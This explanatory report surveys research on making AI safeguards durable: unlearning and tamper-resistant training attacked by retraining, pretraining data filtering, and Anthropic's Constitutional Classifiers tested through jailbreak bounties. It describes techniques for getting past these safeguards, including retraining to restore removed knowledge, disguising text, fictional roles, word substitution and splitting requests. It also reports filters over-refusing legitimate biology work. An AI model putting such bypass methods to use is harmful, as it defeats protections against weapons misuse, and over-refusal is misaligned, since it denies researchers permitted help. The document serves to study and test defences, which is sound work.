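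K-FADE reduced the biology score to 30.1%, about the same as RMU, and changed the model's answers to 30,000 everyday instructions less than RMU or ELM did. It held up better than the other two methods when the model was retrained on the Wikipedia articles, but 200 steps of training on related papers restored nearly all the biology knowledge. None of the methods that McKinney and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning, and they say that their own method does not protect open models.

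A provider that keeps the weights has another option. It can save the change that unlearning made and add it again later:

protected weights = retrained weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

If unlearning lowered one weight from 2.0 to 1.4, the saved change is −0.6. When a customer's training raises the original weight from 2.0 to 2.3, the provider adds the saved change and serves the customer a model with a weight of 1.7. This takes one addition per weight, so it uses almost no compute compared with unlearning from scratch. Adding the saved change lowered the biology score even in models that had just trained on part of the forget set, and K-FADE's saved change worked better than those from RMU or ELM.

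This would suit companies that let customers retrain a closed model through a paid service, since customers supply data but never handle the weights. The company could reapply the change after every job without judging whether the data was dangerous, which is a considerable advantage if harmless-looking text can bring the knowledge back. A customer who expected this might still look for training data that counteracts the saved change, so the company would need to test for that before relying on this method.

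## Open models built to resist retraining

A company can reapply a saved unlearning change after each retraining job only if it keeps the weights private. In a published model, the protection has to survive retraining on its own. Some researchers have tried to make finished models resist retraining. Others leave dangerous text out of the training data, so that retraining has no dangerous knowledge to restore.

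### Rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR, a method that includes a simulated attacker in training. In Che and colleagues' comparison, TAR resisted tampering but left the model hardly able to hold a conversation.

TAR begins with a simple kind of unlearning that pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards random values. A training loop is then meant to make the unlearning last. In the bakery's case, the developer would copy the model, retrain the copy on cake recipes for 64 steps as an attacker might, and measure how well the copy predicts the walnut cake recipe. The developer would then adjust the original model so that a copy retrained in the same way would predict the recipe less well, throw the copy away, and repeat the process with another simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues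 ran 750 rounds of this on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

The training minimises

λ₁ × average over simulated attacks of T(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × R(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after the simulated retraining. T is low if the retrained copy still fails on dangerous text. R is low if the original model keeps its general ability, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two.

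Tracing how each original weight affects the result 64 steps later may not be feasible, so TAR simplifies the problem by treating the attack as a fixed change added to the weights. Suppose a weight starts at 2.0 and the simulated attack moves it to 2.3. If lowering it from 2.3 would make the retrained copy worse at dangerous text, the developer lowers the original weight slightly from 2.0. This assumes the next attack will move the weight in much the same way.

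The choice of T mattered. Earlier work had tried to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that training a model this way made the errors rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker then recovered. They instead rewarded high entropy, meaning that the retrained copy should spread probability evenly over the possible next words. In their simulations, this eventually held the attacker back at every step.

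The results looked very good. The unprotected model scored 70.5% on the WMDP biology questions. TAR cut this to 28.1%, and 26 retraining attacks raised it to an average of only 35.2%, recovering about 17% of the lost points. The same attacks raised RMU's score from 31.2% to 64.9%, recovering about 86%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points across their biology, chemistry and cybersecurity models, and that it was less reliable against attacks that train a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

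*Representation noising*, or RepNoise, has no simulated attacker. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, wanted to destroy the information an attacker would need, by training the model to minimise

retain loss − α × forget loss + β × noise loss

The first term preserves useful answers and the second makes harmful answers less likely. The noise loss measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, so minimising it should leave little information in them to recover. RMU is similar, but moves activations towards one fixed target. The team reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

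### Running the same attacks again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), a team from Princeton University and Google, then tested both groups' published models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They mostly used the kinds of retraining that the original teams had claimed their models could resist, and they started from those teams' own code.

Qi and colleagues' smallest change was to shuffle the retraining text. The original code for both TAR and RepNoise presented the text in the same order every time, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different orders. For TAR, they repeated three attacks. Two had originally failed completely, and the third had raised the biology score to about 45%. With shuffling, the highest-scoring of the five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, a recovered share of roughly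 three-quarters or more. For RepNoise, the most harmful run under two of the three training settings left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

The originally reported results were within the range of the new ones, so nobody had misreported anything. But a developer learns very little from one run, because an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, as with repeated jailbreak attempts.

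Qi and colleagues also replaced the original teams' training software with a widely used library, which made the attacks more consistent and generally more successful. When they looked at why TAR resisted some attacks, they found that the weight updates in the first few steps of retraining became so large that they seemed to break the model. Tamirisa and colleagues thought they had solved a very similar problem by rewarding entropy. An attack that avoided this early instability restored most of the biology score every time, using about as much computation as the original attacks.

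This may also explain why TAR looked stronger in Che and colleagues' comparison. Retraining there lasted at most 16 steps, compared with 1,000 in the attacks by Qi and colleagues, and a defence that disrupts the start of retraining will do well in a short test.

### Averages and overlapping tests

Security depends on the best attack, but the TAR results were averages across attacks. According to Qi and colleagues, the version they examined listed 28 attacks on the biology model, and 20 were variations on retraining with the same collection of biology text. Only two used a technique that trains a small set of added weights, which Tamirisa's team already knew to be effective. If 26 attacks leave a model's score at 25% and two restore it to 65%, the average is about 28%, and the model looks safe even though two attacks work.

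About 75% of the questions in RepNoise's tests also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it, so the tests can't show much about how the model will respond to new questions.

Both defences also failed when the models were retrained on unrelated text. Retraining TAR on the text it was supposed to retain largely restored its biology score, and retraining RepNoise on 100 harmless examples largely restored the harmful answers it was meant to remove. As with the methods in the previous section, the information was probably still in the models.

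Even without retraining, the first published TAR model could answer more questions correctly than its score suggested. It scored about 25% when the test compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers.

### Side effects and the reply

Tamirisa's team had measured how much TAR reduced general ability with a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Qi and colleagues tested both published versions of the biology model on a wider range of tasks.

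| Test | Before TAR | TAR, version 1 | TAR, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Conversation (out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

A ten-point loss of general knowledge might be acceptable in exchange for real protection against biological weapons. Losing nearly all ability at school mathematics would make the model useless to most people. TAR also weakened the refusals the model had learned earlier, so the model answered harmful requests on other subjects more often. A developer who tested only biology would have missed the weaker refusals and the losses in general knowledge and mathematics.

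The TAR team released version 2 after the first re-tests, explaining that the text version 1 was supposed to retain had included many biology passages by mistake. At the team's request, Qi and colleagues used version 2 for most of their published results. Version 2 no longer scored higher in the chat format, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is.

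Tamirisa and colleagues have also narrowed their claim. According to Qi and colleagues, an earlier version of the Tamirisa paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of retraining. In a later version, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" and thank several members of the Princeton team for discussions. They also argue that developers can patch specific weaknesses as they find them. That is plausible for a closed model, but a patch can't reach copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

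Qi and colleagues do not dismiss such defences. TAR made some attacks less reliable, and a defence might still stop ordinary users from removing safeguards by accident. They compare testing these defences to certifying a safe. One rating means that the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it does not cover explosives. Claims about open models are rarely so specific about the attacks they cover, although *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a benchmark for systematically testing defences against retraining and other tampering.

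### Filtering the library

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the knowledge out of the model entirely. Checking hundreds of millions of documents with a capable AI model would be very expensive, so they used a cheap test to decide which ones needed a closer look.

They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set. The rest could go to a small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents to distinguish text about the dangerous subject from text that only used some of its vocabulary. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

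The bakery could do the same by flagging every page that mentions both walnuts and sponge. The classifier would then remove the recipes but keep an article about cleaning kitchens.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The control model used unfiltered data. For one filtered model, they removed every document containing two or more of the key terms, about 8% of the main collection and 9% of the more specialised text used at the end of training. For another, they used the classifier in that final stage to keep harmless documents that contained those terms, which cut the share removed there to about 5%. Both filtered models trained on as many tokens as the control, so the amount of training text does not explain their weaker knowledge of biology.

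The researchers also had to fix the WMDP biology test, because someone who knows no biology can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second test in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not decline overall.

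### What 10,000 steps showed

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by retraining them on the papers about biological threats for 10,000 steps, using about 305 million tokens. They report that the models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected by circuit breaking, which the previous section called representation rerouting. Retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

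The Wikipedia result is consistent with the knowledge being missing rather than hidden. The filtered models also serve as the control that most unlearning studies lack. The unlearned models in Che and colleagues' tests regained most of their scores within 16 steps. The models and attacks differed, so the step counts aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large.

In absolute terms, 305 million tokens is a small amount of text, about 1/1,800 of what the model was trained on, and the attack took around 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps of retraining can probably run thousands. They expect collecting good text to be the harder part, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Real weapons information would be harder to assemble than a research stand-in, though only one group would have to do it.

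### When the answer is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models use information supplied in a prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then asked the filtered models the questions with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model adds little if it only repeats what the user could have found with the same search tool. The danger is greater when the model explains a difficult paper or combines several, and a multiple-choice reading test doesn't measure either ability.

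Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering and circuit breaking together also resisted some other attacks better than either did alone. But none of the tested defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

The same weakness can be useful in a closed model. A company could keep information about dangerous biology out of the weights, store it in a separate database, and give only trusted researchers access.

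### Finer filters and removable weights

Removing whole documents is wasteful, because a medical textbook may contain only a few dangerous paragraphs. It can also miss a dangerous sentence in a document about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve related subjects such as biology.

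Across models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering had a larger effect as models grew. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered model's predictions of medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. These ratios measure how little medicine the filtered models had learned. An attacker would not need 7,000 times the computation to restore that knowledge. In a separate retraining test, filtering was ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method.

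Every filter makes mistakes. When O'Brien and colleagues' classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous biology documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Flagging documents more strictly would spare more harmless ones but let more dangerous ones through. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that tolerates such mistakes.

Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for dangerous knowledge. When the model trains on text labelled dangerous, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on text labelled safe, the method switches those weights off so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Training on text with an uncertain label can change all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

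Unlabelled dangerous text also tends to change mainly the reserved weights, which already handle that subject. If the bakery's filter misses one walnut cake recipe, much of what the model learns from it should still end up in the weights the developer will delete. In tests with models of 8 million to 64 million parameters, less of this knowledge leaked into the other weights in the larger models.

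The team also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The model with deleted weights needed 92 million tokens of retraining to return to the original level of biology knowledge, compared with 13 million for an RMU model. Ordinary filtering raised the requirement to 85 million tokens when it removed only biology articles, and to 92 million when it also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The new method was therefore not clearly more durable than filtering. It kept more general knowledge for the same loss of biology, but training was 6% slower.

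Moving knowledge out of a finished model is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to shift hazardous knowledge into added "experts" (parts of a network that handle particular inputs) and then delete those experts. Deletion alone left 30.5 to 36.6 points of the WMDP biology score in the remaining weights, and the method needed a further cleanup. That cleanup has to suppress knowledge already spread through a trained model, which ordinary unlearning has struggled to do.

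### Making the missing knowledge harder to learn

A developer might be able to make a model slow to learn something it doesn't already know. O'Brien and colleagues tried to do this by adding false information about biological threats near the end of training. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the false text still taught them the subject's vocabulary.

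Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by suppressing medical knowledge throughout pre-training. They alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To bring a one-billion-parameter model trained this way up to an unfiltered model's level, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as when the training data had only been filtered.

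This is the largest gain over filtering in these studies, but TAR is a reason for caution. Suppression may leave the model in a state where ordinary retraining works poorly, and an attacker who understands why may find a way around it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) raises the same concern more directly because it proposes to weaken the training signal that passes through selected parts of a finished model. Both methods need testing by people who study the defence and design attacks against it.

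### What a capable attacker would gain

These studies all measure how much of a safeguard survives retraining. A developer deciding whether to publish a model also needs to know how dangerous it would be with no safeguard left. OpenAI tried to find this out for its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas. For biology, they rewarded it for success on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking exercises in which it could write and run code. This is a more demanding test than retraining on a collection of papers, because it trains the model to use knowledge and tools together.

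The retrained model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below OpenAI's "High" capability level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

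The case for release here depended on the model being too weak to cross OpenAI's threshold even in expert hands, not on a durable safeguard. That argument is sound, but it will stop working when open models become capable enough. OpenAI also tested its own product, and its best attack gives only a lower bound on what retraining can achieve, because attackers can apply better training methods to the same weights years later.

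### Facts, skills and tendencies

Filtering was clearly more durable than unlearning in these experiments. It did better in all three studies that compared it with methods applied to finished models, and those studies covered different subjects and model sizes. However, the largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters, and all the retraining tests used stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

Filtering's advantage seems greatest for specific facts found in a recognisable set of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering works for hazardous biology but not for toxicity. A model can't infer how a particular virus mutated, but it can form insults from words it learned in harmless contexts. O'Brien and colleagues also tested another team's models, which had been trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain than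 unfiltered ones.

General skills are harder to keep out of a model because it can learn them from scattered fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Shilov and colleagues tried to keep Spanish out of a small model trained on children's stories, and found that filtering became much less effective once the filter missed a few Spanish stories. Their removable weights were less affected. So filtering can remove a skill if its training text is distinctive, but the filter has to be nearly perfect.

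Hacking is likely to be a difficult case for filtering. Much of it is reading code, finding mistakes and trying things until one works, and good programmers need the same skills. A filter could remove descriptions of particular attacks, but hardly the general skill without making the model bad at programming. The studies of filtering described here did not test this. Models that design proteins may also behave differently from language models, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the same results hold for them.

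Developers have to aim a filter at a particular danger in advance, so a general clean-up of the training data can't replace a targeted filter. Beam's developers, for example, removed sexual content and personal information, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves filters for individual harms for later.

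## Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons requests

A company that keeps its model's weights private can leave dangerous knowledge in the model and control who gets it. Anthropic has done this since May 2025 with *Constitutional Classifiers*, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons without changing the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), some customers with a legitimate need can use a model without these filters after Anthropic vets them.

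### Written rules and invented examples

The method starts with a *constitution*, a list of written rules about what users may and may not get. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of permitting explanations of high-school chemistry but forbidding help with purifying restricted chemicals. Without the rules about what is permitted, the bakery's classifier might block every mention of walnuts.

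A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes requests and answers in every category. Anthropic translates and rewords these examples, disguises some with known jailbreak techniques, and has a model write new attacks. It adds harmless text from contractors and trains the classifiers on all of it. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples without collecting any by hand.

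The first system had two classifiers. One read the user's request. The other read the answer as the model wrote it and estimated after each token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. Because this check ran while the model was writing, users could read the text as it appeared instead of waiting for a check at the end.

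Sharma and colleagues had first tried training the model itself on successful attacks, but found that this did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. A separate classifier is also easier to retrain, because the developer doesn't have to change the main model.

### The first 3,000 hours

Someone with little training would need many correct answers to make a weapon, and could not easily tell which answers were right. Sharma and colleagues therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks. To count as universal for them, a jailbreak had to reliably get detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of requests.

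Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, which runs *bug bounties* (programmes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws). About 183 actively participated. They could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got the prototype to answer all ten questions about weapons. A language model scored each answer against a list of details that an unguarded model usually gave, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

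None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Anthropic estimates the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so it reports "over 3,000 hours". The estimate relies partly on participants' own accounts of their time.

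One report seemed to succeed, but it exploited a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifier. That is fair for judging the method, but an attacker could benefit from a failure in any part of the system.

The automatic scoring probably rated some reports too highly. Participants could earn points by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless, or by getting a very long answer that happened to include many of the listed details.

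A more serious problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public website. A filter that blocks that much will stop many attacks, but Anthropic could not have sold a product that refused so many ordinary requests.

### A lighter version

Sharma and colleagues then built smaller classifiers with a much longer list of permitted content, and aimed them only at chemical weapons. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

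Human attackers spent thousands of hours testing the prototype with the 44% refusal rate. The 0.38-point increase was measured on the lighter version, which had been tested only with automated attacks when the paper appeared. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, the false refusal rate was about 1.74%. This is some evidence that a narrower filter refuses fewer harmless requests, although the 0.38-point and 1.74% figures do not measure quite the same thing.

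To connect their results to real harm, Sharma and colleagues imagine a project with N steps in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. The chance of getting detailed answers to every step is

0.6^N

For ten steps, that is about 0.6%. The calculation assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, and they are probably neither. Attackers got past the filters on the easiest of the ten questions in more than 30 reports and on the hardest in only four, so the filters would be much less effective against a project made up of easy steps. An attacker may also fill some gaps from a textbook. Sharma and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration.

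### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safeguards against chemical weapons questions. Participants had a week to get through eight questions, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. The count of 339 participants appears to cover only people who passed the first question, so more may have tried.

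Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two people, had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another participant's jailbreak borderline because that participant had fed in parts of one answer and changed the method considerably for some of the questions. The successful approaches included disguising the text, setting up fictional roles and replacing telltale words with harmless ones. Anthropic paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

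Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Participants who had answered seven questions still needed at least three more hours for the eighth, so their methods did not transfer to a new question without further work.

The winning answers also contained less detail than an unguarded model would have given. Anthropic's average scores for the eight questions add up to 38.7 points for jailbroken answers, which is 69% of the roughly 56 points for unguarded ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that jailbreaks make a model less useful, but it acknowledges that people moved on as soon as they passed and had no reason to improve their answers. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unguarded ones.

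The attackers had some advantages they would lack in real life. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to carry out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and retrained them after a successful attack.

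### Patching within days

Anthropic tested how much that retraining would help. It split about 16,000 prompts from the earlier bounty programme by date, generated variations on the first half, trained a new classifier on those variations, and tested the classifier on the second half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days.

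However, the test is less demanding than it looks, because both halves came from one programme, so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones, and none of the participants was responding to the new classifier. The retraining also made the filter block more harmless material, raising false refusals on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had established whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. It warned that these classifiers might be less robust than those in the public challenge because they were smaller and meant to produce fewer false refusals. It expected that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This forecast assumes that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic is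 less confident about attackers who could do harm with only brief help.

Anthropic also does not intend the filters to stop every jailbreak that works on a single question, hide facts that anyone can look up, or address harms unrelated to chemical or biological weapons.

### Why the first design failed

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further attacks exposed. Some attackers broke a forbidden request into pieces that looked harmless separately and had the model put them together. Others got the model to disguise its answer, so that a classifier checking only the answer did not flag it.

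Suppose a customer gets the bakery's model to call walnuts "pebbles". The answer alone would look like a strange but harmless text about toasting pebbles, but a filter that also reads the request can identify the pebbles as walnuts.

These disguises can make the model worse at its task. On a test of graduate-level science, one attack of this general kind cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find a third method that lowers the model's performance even less.

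Their remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which reads each part of an answer together with the request that led to it. This made the disguises harder to use, but the filter took 50% more compute to run than the pair it replaced. They made up for this by screening in two stages. The first classifier uses little compute, reads everything, and passes anything suspicious to a better classifier that uses more. Because the first stage only passes exchanges on, it can flag harmless ones quite often without annoying users.

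### A probe that reuses the model's own work

In the final design, the first stage is a *linear probe*. As the main model writes, it already computes thousands of activations for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results:

probability of harm = σ(w·a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations, w is the list of learned numbers, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any total into a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for a typical open model. Even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

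It is hard to train a probe to judge unfinished answers because a harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same words. Ordinary training would teach the probe to give those words an intermediate harm score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a high score on a single token would not end a conversation.

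The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where a separate classifier reads the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores, before converting them into a probability:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.10 − 0.45, or 0.65. Combining the probe and classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 saved exchanges from human attackers, the probe paired with a separate classifier did better than two separate classifiers, which agreed with each other more often.

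### One serious flaw in 198,000 attempts

Cunningham and colleagues asked paid attackers to answer eight questions and counted a *high-risk vulnerability* whenever one method passed on more than five. A universal jailbreak had to pass on all eight, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model each time. The January 2026 preprint of their paper gives these results for four systems:

| System | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Attacks that passed all eight | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
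|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives different main figures, including a refusal rate of 0.036%, because it presents the system without the probe as the final one.

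Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one serious flaw took 30 hours to find, and exploiting it did not work on all eight questions.

The final system clearly needs much less computation than the earlier one. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the earlier system. The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few flaws. If the final system were no better than the first in the table, testers would still find one flaw or none in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. There is stronger evidence that checking whole exchanges helps. The three systems that do so had eight flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the system that doesn't. But this comparison is also imperfect, because Anthropic changed the guarded model between campaigns, and for the last two it also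 changed the rewards and half the questions.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the first paper. But Anthropic later measured the older design at 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the classifiers scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of the flagged requests may have been dangerous.

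### Who was looking

Attackers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours. The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on their rate of finding one at about one per 580 hours, but this limit applies only to similar attackers working in the same way.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the system without the probe, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's results therefore did not show that this system had no universal jailbreak. For the final system, the preprint gives results only from the bounty programme.

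Independent testers have also broken the classifiers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute's red team leader describes working with Anthropic to find and fix several attacks on them. In February 2026, the institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that, after months of research, it had found universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic agreed would have met its bounty programme's standard.

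Rewards may explain part of the difference between paid volunteers and dedicated experts. The top prize rose from $15,000 in the first study to $35,000 in the later ones, but most participants earned nothing. Total payments divided by estimated hours come to about $20 an hour for the first study and $15 for the public challenge, where Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day. A skilled security researcher can earn far more elsewhere. A criminal buyer might pay more than Anthropic for a working method, and Anthropic says it watches black markets partly for this reason.

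Anthropic told participants in the first study how the system worked, and its graders gave them feedback that a real attacker would not have. Participants in the later programmes could practise on old questions with the scoring lists available. However, a patient group of attackers could spend months on the problem, and none of these campaigns tested what happens if someone steals the weights and runs the model without any classifier.

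The strict definition of success also hides some failures. Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's reply, in effect, is its assumption that an attacker needs help with nearly every step. But someone who already knows most of the steps needs much less help, and a method that gets answers to six of the eight questions could be enough for them. Cunningham and colleagues partly address this objection by counting high-risk vulnerabilities as well as universal jailbreaks.

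The filters still make attacks harder. Before them, published jailbreaks let almost anyone get past the refusals of most models. The people who have broken the classifiers since then needed dozens of hours, or expert skills and special tools. The effort focused on a narrow danger but allowed a very broad range of techniques, and each round of attacks gave Anthropic something specific to fix. UK AISI recommends that developers also look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss an attack that is obvious from the account's history.

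### The cost to biologists

The 0.05% refusal rate is an average over all users, and biologists are probably refused more often. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and the lighter 2025 filter had a similar problem with chemistry.

Wintermute and 15 co-authors (2026) measured how often AI systems from several providers refuse legitimate biology work, using a benchmark called BioSecBench-Refusal. It contains 61 legitimate analyses adapted from published biology and 46 fictional tasks that look like research but conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many of the systems refused legitimate tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the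 providers' filters, which acted before the model began reasoning about the task.

A filter that refuses both kinds of task equally often is not distinguishing between them. The results mean that a provider can't make up for a weak filter by lowering its threshold, because the extra refusals would fall mostly on honest users. The hazardous tasks were an unusually hard test because they were written to look innocent, so the results don't show that these filters miss open requests for a weapon.

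Anthropic accepted many such refusals in 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5, a more capable model. It said it had blocked biology requests broadly at launch so that people in other fields could use the model, and that it knew this would frustrate biologists. Users whose requests set off a classifier got an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, this happened to almost all biology questions at first, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. An update in August 2026 cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%.

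Sending a request to a weaker model is a sensible compromise for a student who wants to know how a vaccine works, but a researcher who needs the stronger model may have to apply for an exemption. The 85% figure measures only how many requests the filter stopped diverting. To judge whether the new filter is better or merely more permissive, Anthropic would have to attack the old and new versions with the same methods and publish both results.

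## The repair of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it blocked requests broadly in two fields, biology and cybersecurity. Researchers quickly found a way around the cyber filters, and the US government restricted the model three days after its release. Anthropic repaired the filters in under three weeks but published little evidence about how well the repair worked.

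### One model with two sets of safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting *vulnerabilities*, software flaws that an attacker could use.

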